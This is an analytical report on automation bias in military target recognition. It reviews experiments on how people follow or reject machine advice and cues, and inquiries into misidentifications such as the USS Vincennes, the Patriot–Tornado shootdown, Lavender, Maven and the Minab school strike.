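General attitudes to AI may be a poor guide to behaviour. In the combined data on cadets and civilians, a person's views on AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. In the robot experiments, people who thought their particular robot was intelligent were more likely to defer to it. An army that wants to know whether its analysts over-rely on a recogniser would probably learn more by asking them about that recogniser than about AI in general, and more still by secretly inserting some wrong labels into its output during an exercise.

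### Why the results differ

The experiments with scored answers can be set side by side, although they measured reliance in different ways.

| Participants | Accuracy before or without advice | Means of checking the advice | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Holbrook and colleagues) | 72% | Memory only | Reversed 58% of answers when the robot disagreed |
| Online adults (Holbrook and colleagues) | 65% | Memory only | Reversed 67% of answers when the machine disagreed |
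| Young civilians (Kahn and colleagues) | 52% in practice | Visible features and a guide | Followed 18% of wrong advice |
| Cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | 77% in practice | Visible features and a guide | Followed 8% of wrong advice |
| Trainee officers, clear video (Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) | 78% | The scene itself | No significant effect |
| Trainee officers, blurred video (Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) | 67% | The scene itself, with difficulty | No significant effect |

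The opportunity to check the machine's advice fits the pattern better than initial accuracy does. The students who gave way to the robot were initially nearly as accurate as the cadets who resisted the algorithm, and considerably more accurate than the young civilians. But once the marked picture had gone, the students had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's advice, while the civilians could look at the aeroplane's tail. The students gave way mostly when they felt unsure. Those who reversed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who held firm.

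If this explanation is right, the same analyst could reject a recogniser's advice on one picture and defer to it on the next. An analyst can form an independent opinion about a tank that fills the screen, but has little basis for one about a truck that covers 12 by 4 pixels, and is then in much the same position as the students. Recognisers also make the most mistakes on small and blurry objects.

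Feedback probably matters for a similar reason. The Australian trainees could see that a label was wrong, and many reported that they immediately stopped trusting the software. The students never learned that the robot was guessing. Military analysts may be closer to the students, since it can take months to establish who was in a bombed building, and sometimes no one ever does. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the record can also be biased when officials assume that the dead were combatants unless someone proves otherwise.

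Military participants deferred less than civilians in these studies, but nobody has shown that training caused this. The cadets, trainees and Israeli personnel all had different tasks from the students in the robot experiment, and none of the researchers randomly assigned people to military or AI training or to no training. A trial that did so, with the same pictures and advice for everyone, could settle the question fairly cheaply.

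People followed the robot even when the stakes were high, but the stakes may affect which advice people follow. Holbrook's participants were less willing to abandon a "civilian" identification than an "enemy" one, and the Israeli personnel were most wary of software when many bystanders could die. Both groups leaned away from killing. The stakes were all imaginary, though, and no participant was under fire or had just lost a friend.

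The quality of the advice is the hardest difference to extrapolate across, because about half the advice was wrong in every experiment in the table. An army would be unlikely to keep a recogniser that inaccurate, and people might rely much more on a better one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Low rates of over-reliance on random advice are therefore weak evidence that people would not over-rely on a machine that is right 95% of the time.

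None of the experiments in the table tested what happens when a machine fails to flag a real target. Researchers have studied such misses mainly in visual search. Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments gave their own answer before seeing the advice, which may have changed how readily they followed it.

### Which mistake costs more

Whether over-reliance or aversion does more damage depends partly on how often each has a chance to occur. Let *m* be the machine's accuracy and *h* the accuracy of the person's first answer, and assume that their errors are independent and that there are only two possible answers. Let *s* be the share of correct first answers that people abandon after wrong advice, and *k* the share of wrong first answers that they keep despite correct advice. Over *N* decisions:

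- errors from following wrong advice = *N* × (1 − *m*) × *h* × *s*
- errors from rejecting correct advice = *N* × *m* × (1 − *h*) × *k*

This example uses 1,000 decisions by people as accurate as the cadets in practice, with *h* at 77%. From the estimates above, *s* was about 10% (20 of 199) and *k* was about 50%.

| Machine's accuracy | Person right, machine wrong | Errors from following | Person wrong, machine right | Errors from rejecting |
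|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 39 | 115 | 58 |
| 95% | 39 | 4 | 219 | 109 |

The advice in the experiments was random, which gave people more than three times as many chances to be misled as to be corrected. If a machine is right 95% of the time, people have nearly six times as many chances to be corrected as to be misled. If they still behaved like the cadets, they would make 113 avoidable errors, almost all by ignoring correct advice.

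They would probably adapt. If experience with the better machine led them to keep only 10% of their wrong answers when its advice was right, but to abandon 60% of their right answers when its advice was wrong, they would make about 22 errors by rejecting good advice and 23 by following bad advice. The total of 45 is far below 113, but an experimenter who measured only responses to wrong advice would report that automation bias had become six times as common.

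The smaller error total isn't necessarily safer, because the formula counts all errors equally. If wrong advice usually labels a civilian aircraft "hostile", and rejecting correct advice usually lets an enemy aircraft pass, people would now accept the machine's wrong advice about roughly 23 civilian aircraft instead of four.

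## Experiments on people searching images with machine cues

In the experiments on advice, people always knew which aircraft, building or person they had to judge. An analyst watching drone footage usually has to find the vehicle first, and a cue such as a box on the screen changes where the analyst looks. A box around a real target helps, but if the recogniser boxes the wrong object or misses the target, the analyst may do worse than with no machine.

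### How a mark shortens the search

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) asked 163 people, most recruited online, to look for a letter T among Ls in grey noise that imitated breast tissue on an X-ray. A third of the pictures contained a T. One of three groups searched without help. The other two saw a red circle around one letter in every picture with a T and in half of the rest. When there was a T, the circle was around it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. Nobody told either group how reliable the circles were.

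| | No circles | Circle on the T 25% of the time | Circle on the T 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ts found when the circle was on the T | – | 84% | 89% |
| Ts found when the circle was on another letter | – | 62% | 42% |
| Ts found overall | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Time taken to answer "no T" correctly (with a circle, in the cued groups) | 4.4 s | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

The more reliable circles helped overall, but when one marked the wrong letter, people found only 42% of the Ts, apparently because they stopped looking too soon. Stopping early was partly a general habit, since the same group was almost as quick on pictures without a circle. People given the unreliable circles still seem to have checked the circled letter early, but they then searched the rest of the picture about as well as people without cues. Moher and colleagues also cite an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which people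 looked at less of the picture when it contained marks.

People found more targets with the reliable circles, so an army would still prefer them. But human checks matter most when the machine is wrong, and people found only 42% of the targets that the reliable machine mismarked, compared with about 63% that they would have found working alone. A reviewer's accuracy without cues is therefore a poor guide to how many of a recogniser's misses they will catch.

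In Moher's experiment, every picture with a T also had a circle somewhere. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that included pictures with a target but no mark. In a similar letter search, 37 people without help found about 74% of the targets. Another 208 people saw blue boxes from a simulated recogniser that was right on 50% to 95% of the pictures, depending on the group. When the recogniser left a target unboxed, these people found it less often than those without help.

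False boxes were much easier to catch, because people only had to look at the letter inside. Nearly everyone checked it when the machine was often wrong. People whose machine was right 95% of the time accepted more of the false boxes, but each person saw only two pictures with a false box, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Among people whose machine was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy handled 67% of its errors correctly, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. Matzen and colleagues take this as a sign that the first group relied on the boxes too heavily. Missing the errors could also have caused the overestimates, since someone who overlooks a machine's errors will conclude that it makes few.

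The US military has known about this trade-off for a long time. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets. Cues helped them find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, an effect psychologists call attentional tunnelling. When the cues were right 75% of the time instead of always, both the benefit and the tunnelling shrank. People relied more on reliable cues when the terrain was more realistic. The sample was small, but the pattern closely resembles the one Moher and colleagues found with letters. For an analyst looking for a launcher, the unexpected object could be a second launcher or a school bus parked nearby.

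### Ignoring false alarms, or accepting them

People can learn to ignore cues that often give false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Matzen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people did a tracking task while a machine alerted them to faults in another system. Frequent false alarms slowed people down because they had to check each one. People also made more errors when the alerts were accurate. A machine that missed faults did less harm because people watched the raw data themselves.

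A US Army-funded experiment with tanks had a different result. In *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (2018), Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues showed 140 students and online workers pictures of grassland and asked them to click on every tank. Tank icons floated above some objects. The errors shown to one group were tanks with no icon, and those shown to the other were houses with an icon.

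Even a few false icons made people perform worse than they did without help, but missing icons never did, because people then searched for longer. As false icons became more common, people searched for less time, missed more real tanks and clicked on more houses, especially distant ones. Overall, the group shown false icons was more than four times as likely to miss a tank as the group with missing icons, although both groups trusted their systems about equally. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the clutter made people give up.

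The design probably exaggerates the difference. At the lowest reliability, the group with missing icons had 36 tanks to find, while the group with false icons had nine tanks and 27 marked houses. In the false-icon group, real targets became rarer as false icons became more common, and rarity alone can make people miss a larger share of them.

In the tracking experiment, ignoring an alert left more time for the other task, while clicking every icon was the quickest way through Monfort's pictures. People may take whichever shortcut saves effort, though neither experiment tested this. If so, the number of clicks needed to reject a target could affect whether analysts start ignoring false alarms or approving them.

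### Rare targets

The rarer a target is, the more likely people are to miss it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and that it is difficult to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that well under 1% of images in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target.

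People searching for rare targets tend to stop sooner and to demand stronger evidence before saying yes. The careful reviewer in the earlier example accepted 90% of military vehicles and 10% of civilian ones. If that reviewer demands stronger evidence, raising the criterion by one standard deviation with no loss of sensitivity, those shares fall to 61% and about 1%. The reviewer misses four times as many military vehicles but approves far fewer civilian ones. Stopping early doesn't bring this benefit, because the reviewer never looks at part of the picture.

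Targets are more common among the objects a recogniser flags than among all objects, but even rarer among the rest. In that example, only about one in 940 unflagged vehicles was military. An analyst looking for targets the recogniser missed therefore has the least reason to expect one, and the boxes around flagged objects draw attention elsewhere.

### Sonar operators awake for more than 24 hours

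Naval personnel search for threats on the seabed in similar conditions. They scroll through long sonar scans from uncrewed vehicles, often while tired, and some scans contain no threat. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, simulated this work at the US Naval Health Research Center. They recruited 41 active-duty personnel trained for the task and analysed data from 36, excluding five who might have slept during the experiment.

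Each operator searched sonar scans at 07:00, 18:00, 00:30 and 07:00 the next morning, without naps or caffeine. The researchers had added ten simulated objects to each real scan, five of them of the type that mattered most in that session. In three sessions, dashed circles marked possible objects of that type, and the operators accepted or rejected each circle. They worked without circles in either the first or the second session, while still alert. They rated their confidence in every find from 1 to 5. The cueing system imitated systems in service and produced both false alarms and misses. Its error rates are secret.

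Cueing didn't improve detection when the operators were alert. They found 79.4% of the main targets with circles and 78.7% without. Each scan held only five such targets, so one miss lowered an operator's detection rate by 20 percentage points, and the results are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Sessions averaged 103 minutes with circles and 89 without, though the evidence for a real difference was weak.

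The published false-alarm rates were about 80% with or without circles, but the calculation leaves out the rocks and fish traps that operators passed over, so it doesn't measure the share of harmless objects they flagged. Their responses to the circles are a clearer measure. When alert, operators accepted 78% of the correct circles and 27% of the false ones. In the earlier formula, acceptance by such an operator multiplies the odds that a cued object is a real target by about 2.9, compared with 9 for the careful reviewer. The operators were trained and had up to three hours for each scan.

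Performance with cues held steady as the operators tired. They found 80.5% of the main targets in the session after midnight and 78.3% the next morning, when they also finished half an hour sooner than in their alert session with cues. But their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 by the last session, while their confidence in correct finds stayed at about 3.6, so the ratings became a poorer guide to which finds were real. In missions, such ratings help decide what the navy sends to check or neutralise an object. The operators' trust in the cueing system also fell, although the system hadn't changed and they accepted and rejected its circles at similar rates.

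Nobody searched without cues while tired, so the experiment can't show whether the cues helped tired operators keep up their performance. Smith and colleagues credit expertise and practice more than the cues, partly because operators in their earlier study also kept up their performance overnight without cues. The tired sessions always came last, so practice could have hidden a decline. The operators were available only during a limited training period, which ruled out a second night.

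### Telling users how often the machine is wrong

Telling people a recogniser's error rate might help them judge it better. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* with 70 people from a Canadian university, who searched sonar images for mines. Half of the images contained one. At one setting, the recogniser raised false alarms on 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. It was right on 83% of the images at both settings. The researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use and what its false-alarm rate was.

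The informed group trusted the machine more, and their readiness to report a mine stayed about the same at both settings. The uninformed group reported mines more readily at the setting where the machine did, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. But the information didn't significantly improve anyone's ability to tell mines from other objects. After practice, participants were right 84% of the time on their own, compared with 81% and 82% with the machine. The machine was no more accurate than its users, so the informed group's greater trust in it was not clearly an improvement.

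The script also overstated the false-alarm rate, to about twice its true value. It told the informed group to expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% of the trials, but those rates applied only to the half without mines.

Even a correctly stated false-alarm rate is hard to use, because precision also depends on the base rate. At the 24% setting, the machine's precision was 79% in this experiment, but it would be less than 4% if only one image in 100 contained a mine. Knocton and colleagues suggest testing the effect of telling users the precision instead. That seems more useful to an analyst, but an army can calculate it only if it knows roughly how common real targets are in the area it is watching.

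### Boxes, glows and threat estimates

The US Army has also tested different ways of drawing the cue. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues (2022) analysed the results of 40 soldiers who each played a checkpoint guard in a virtual reality headset. As a figure in uniform walked towards them, the soldiers had to judge from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in nearby windows. In different rounds, the figure had a yellow box around it, a soft yellow glow or no cue. About a third of the civilians in the street were wrongly highlighted in the same way.

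Neither cue helped the soldiers notice the figure sooner or identify it more accurately. The cues did not cause clear tunnelling either, since the soldiers reported 87.5% of the people in the windows overall. The glow may have caused some, because with it they reported 90% of the people who appeared at preset times but 81% of those who appeared while they were looking at the figure. They also found the glow more frustrating than having no cue, perhaps because it flickered.

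These results are weak evidence that boxes are harmless. Tunnelling mainly makes people miss what they don't expect, and the soldiers expected a figure because one appeared in one of the same four windows in about 80% of rounds. The cues also carried no information about which side the figure was on, so they could hardly have improved that judgement.

A follow-up, *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), analysed data from 29 soldiers who saw either a plain box or a box with an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy. The estimate appeared as a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots, and became more accurate as the figure came closer. The estimate didn't improve the soldiers' accuracy overall.

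It did seem to change the kind of mistake soldiers made about figures that wore clear camouflage but started far away. With the plain box, the soldiers were wrong in an estimated 18% of their "enemy" answers and 38% of their "friend" answers. With the dots, the rates were 33% and 37%. The soldiers had largely lost their usual caution before calling someone an enemy, and in a real engagement the extra wrong "enemy" answers would be attacks on their own side. Gardony and colleagues think the soldiers trusted the display more when they couldn't see the figure well, much as people in the advice experiments deferred most when they couldn't check.

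However, the ranges around the two estimates for "enemy" overlap, at 6–34% and 20–47%. The soldiers also answered after only 3.3 seconds on average, probably while the display's estimate was still rough. A display that showed its estimate only after it had settled might have done less harm.

### From sonar and simulators to drone video

The tendency to neglect unmarked parts of an image probably carries over to drone video, since it appeared in letter searches and among military personnel flying a simulated drone. Live video could make the neglect worse, because a truck that leaves the drone's view may not come back, whereas a sonar operator can stop scrolling and look again. The rare-target effect very likely carries over too, because trained screeners show it in their own work.

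The lack of benefit for alert sonar operators is harder to extrapolate. They were already finding most of the targets, and they had the same amount of imagery to search in both conditions. A recogniser running on 20 video feeds can flag footage that nobody would otherwise have seen. An experiment that compares the same images with and without cues can't measure that benefit.

None of these experiments tested analysts on real drone video with boxes that flicker, jump between vehicles or show a vehicle type and confidence score. They also didn't measure whether a box around a suspected launcher makes an analyst overlook civilians standing next to it. It is also unknown whether such cues help or hurt tired drone crews. Researchers could test both questions by showing analysts recorded clips with and without boxes, early and late in a long shift, and including bystanders near the vehicle in some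 clips.

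## Misidentifications in combat: inquiries and strike records

Experiments can't reproduce a gunfight at sea or the first night of a war, so evidence about misidentifications in those conditions comes from military inquiries and journalists. Nearly all of it concerns errors that ended in disaster. These records can explain how a particular mistake happened, but not how often similar mistakes happen, because militaries don't open inquiries when an operator catches a wrong label in time. The two cases with the fullest official accounts also involve radar rather than cameras, and accounts of the recent AI cases come largely from anonymous sources.

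### The airliner and the USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide what to do about the aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed and had collected accurate data.

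Aegis tracked the aircraft but couldn't identify its type, and Crowe pointed out that no one had ever claimed it could. The crew had to identify the type themselves, partly from the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers coded queries in several modes. Flight 655 was answering in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. But the sailor responsible for identification also saw at least one reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

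The airliner wasn't transmitting in Mode II. The sailor had set the equipment to pick up replies from around Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield where the flight began, and someone had to change that setting by hand to follow the aircraft. The Mode II reply may therefore have come from another plane. One officer suggested the contact might be commercial, but nobody else in the command centre questioned the F-14 label.

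The crew's mistake about altitude is harder to explain. Their reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might, and 20 to 30 seconds later Rogers decided to fire. The airliner was actually above 13,000 feet and climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Three others on watch also believed it was descending, but the investigators couldn't tell whether they had concluded this independently. If they had simply heard the first report, their agreement added little evidence that it was correct.

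Crowe called this the most puzzling mistake of all, and the investigators never reconciled it with the recorded data. The reassigned track number that Jatho and Kroll describe would account for it, and "human error" would then be only a partial explanation.

Crowe didn't think the errors changed the outcome. In his view, without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. It was flying towards the ship from an airfield that Iran also used for fighters, and it didn't answer repeated radio warnings. His argument is plausible for the label but less convincing for the reported descent, which by his own account could have confirmed a decision Rogers was still forming.

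Crowe also had a stake in the answer, because he had first told the public that the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 miles per hour and outside its normal air corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). The investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, contradicted him on all three points.

Crowe suggested modest remedies. He wanted the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display, since a sailor who sees only an altitude has to remember the previous one to know whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. He also thought a senior officer should confirm any important report that arrives just as the captain is about to fire.

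### A British jet labelled as a missile

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had wrongly classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew believed the classification, which appeared on their screen as a missile coming straight at them.

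The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains why the computer applied that label. It classified tracks by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of a transponder reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

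The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with a focus on generic threats instead of false alarms. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

The transponder query added little as a check on the computer, because the computer's criteria already included a missing reply as a sign of a missile. A crew member who took the missing reply as confirmation would have been counting the same fact twice.

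The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The missile battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power might not have answered in that mode either.

The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a factor. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The missile was launched by people, and the board thought they would have been more likely to recognise the jet as friendly if they had seen more of the surrounding air traffic.

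*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that American investigators blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concern the Patriot's software, procedures or crew. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different repairs. A working transponder would have saved this Tornado, but the Patriot would have applied the same broad criteria to the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

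The *Vincennes* crew would have done better to trust their equipment more, and the Patriot crew to trust theirs less. A general instruction to crews in either direction would therefore help in one case and hurt in the other.

Both crews also treated the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. Suppose hostile aircraft never answer a challenge, while harmless ones fail to answer one time in 20. Silence then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 20. If 1,000 harmless aircraft fly past for every hostile one, a silent aircraft is still 50 times as likely to be harmless as hostile. During a battle the share of hostile aircraft may be far higher, but a captain has no good way of knowing by how much.

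### A vehicle that people had missed

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American surveillance was focused on the compound, Project Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it.

Shabibi (2026) recounts this incident in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, drawing on Katrina Manson's book on Maven, which first revealed the software's role. Helicopters hit the vehicle and killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press.

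If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was inside. A test of detection would not record that as an error. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, which it opened after NPR investigated. It isn't publicly clear what label the software displayed or how long anyone studied the vehicle before the attack.

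Better detection can put more civilians at risk even when nobody's judgement gets worse, because analysts can only misjudge the cars they notice. If they notice 60 of the 100 civilian cars near a raid and wrongly judge 5% of those to be hostile, they endanger three cars. With software that points out all 100, the same error rate would endanger five. The software would also reveal more of the real threats to soldiers on the ground, who would be at greater risk without it.

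### Lavender and the ranking of people

Lavender, an Israeli system often mentioned in discussions of AI target recognition, reportedly ranked people by analysing surveillance data about them. It was not mainly an image recogniser. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that the system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war.

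According to Abraham's sources, the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. For junior suspects, an officer might then spend about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, but this is a rough figure. If the sample contained 300 names, a standard 95% interval would run from about 7% to 14%. One source said the size of the list depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lowering that threshold would normally add people with weaker evidence against them. The army hasn't published the sample, so outsiders can't judge how accurately the checkers identified militants.

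The reported review could hardly have corrected such errors, because confirming that a target is a man catches only the cases where the system has marked a woman. If the system had wrongly marked a man, the chance that the reviewer would accept the error was close to 100%, compared with the 10% or 40% assumed in the earlier example.

The Israel Defense Forces denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. The army described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The first denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk, reported by the Guardian in April 2024, in which an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool that starts with known militants and looks for others like them. The talk doesn't show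 how carefully officers checked the names during the war, which is the more important part of the dispute.

Retellings have also introduced mistakes. The figure of 37,000 is the number of people Lavender reportedly marked, not the number Israel attacked or killed. The 20-second figure comes from an account of how some officers handled some targets and is not a measured average. Retellings often confuse Lavender with the Gospel, a separate Israeli system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets.

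### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Gulf News) notes that there has been no final count.

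The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American target records still classified the building as military.

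Within days of the strike on a school in Iran, many people blamed AI. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributed the strike to human error, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. A fixed site like the school would have come from a target list that the United States had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed the changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare old and new images or search the internet.

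Later reporting supported his account of where the error began. According to a June report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry in that database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

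The wrong label therefore came from people, and no published evidence shows that an image recogniser classified the school as a military building. But according to the account officials gave in September, software played a part in what happened next. The uncorrected record went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, and the site emerged among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this.

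Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding defects in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both sides have reasons to shift the blame, and the officials spoke anonymously. Their accounts could both be true, since software can meet the terms of its contract while its users rely on it for something else.

If the officials are right, this was automation bias of the kind in which people miss a problem because a machine didn't flag it. The absence of a warning is reassuring only if the software would have given one. Let *s* be the chance of no warning when a target record is out of date, and *g* the chance of no warning when it is correct. Then:

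odds that the record is out of date, given no warning = prior odds × (*s* / *g*)

If the software doesn't check for stale records, *s* and *g* are both 1, and the absence of a warning leaves the odds unchanged. If a check caught 80% of stale records and never flagged a correct one, the absence of a warning would cut the odds to a fifth of their previous value.

After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. It might well have caught the one behind this strike, given how much public evidence there was. But it also gives staff more reason to rely on Maven for such warnings, which could make them less likely to notice stale records it misses.

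Another explanation for the error is the speed and volume of the campaign. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped staff do in several minutes much of the list-making that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. If one target record in 500 is dangerously out of date, a campaign of 100 strikes will probably hit none of those sites, but a campaign of 1,000 will hit two on average.

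A faster campaign also leaves less time for checks, and the Pentagon had fewer people to make them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to reduce civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. If each check took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take ten people about two working days and one person about 21. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this both to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning, and said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the target.

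It's also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional step that checks the intelligence behind a target. Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The outdated record is the best-supported cause, because correcting it would have taken the school off the target list. Speed explains this strike less well than it explains the risks of the whole campaign, since the record had gone uncorrected for years, through several reviews, before anyone was in a hurry. But the final days before the strike were the last chance to catch the error, and haste, missing staff and misplaced trust in Maven all made that less likely.

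A United Nations fact-finding mission was more severe, saying on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission considered the failure to verify the target reckless because the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The US government rejected the report.

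According to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Pentagon officials did not mention this in their account of an outdated building record. Both accounts could be true, but preventing each error would require a different check. A tip about a person's whereabouts needs to be checked on the day of the strike, and comparing old and new satellite images might not show that it was wrong.

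The Pentagon's own report could help resolve this, but it was still unpublished in early December. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly complete for months. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

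### Somalia before and after Maven

Comparing many strikes could, in principle, show whether AI makes them more or less dangerous for civilians. Shabibi attempted this for Somalia, where Maven arrived at the Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Its developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

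The headline of Shabibi's (2026) version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, suggests a link between the two events. But a rise after Maven's arrival doesn't show that Maven caused it, and the number of American strikes that used its algorithms is still classified. The more cautious finding, that the record contains no sign of a benefit, is better supported. It is a useful answer to officials who say that AI makes strikes more precise, because they have the data that could prove it and haven't released them.

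US airstrikes in Somalia also became more frequent. The United States carried out 48 during Barack Obama's eight years as president and 63 in 2019 alone, according to a count quoted by Common Dreams. Al Jazeera's Arabic site, citing the Guardian, reports 219 in Donald Trump's first term. The average therefore rose from six a year to about 55. If deaths per strike had halved, deaths per year would still have more than quadrupled.

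Dividing deaths by strikes removes that problem, but it can also hide deaths. If Maven helped the military find more people to attack, it caused part of the rise in strikes, and a death rate per strike would not show the extra deaths. An analyst therefore needs the total number of deaths, the rate per strike, and a rough estimate of how many strikes would have happened without the software.

The Pentagon changed its rules for drone strikes at nearly the same time. In 2017, it lowered the threshold for strikes, let lower-ranking commanders authorise them and required less certainty about civilian casualties, according to Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths without AI. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known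 wars, so looser practice on the ground may also have contributed.

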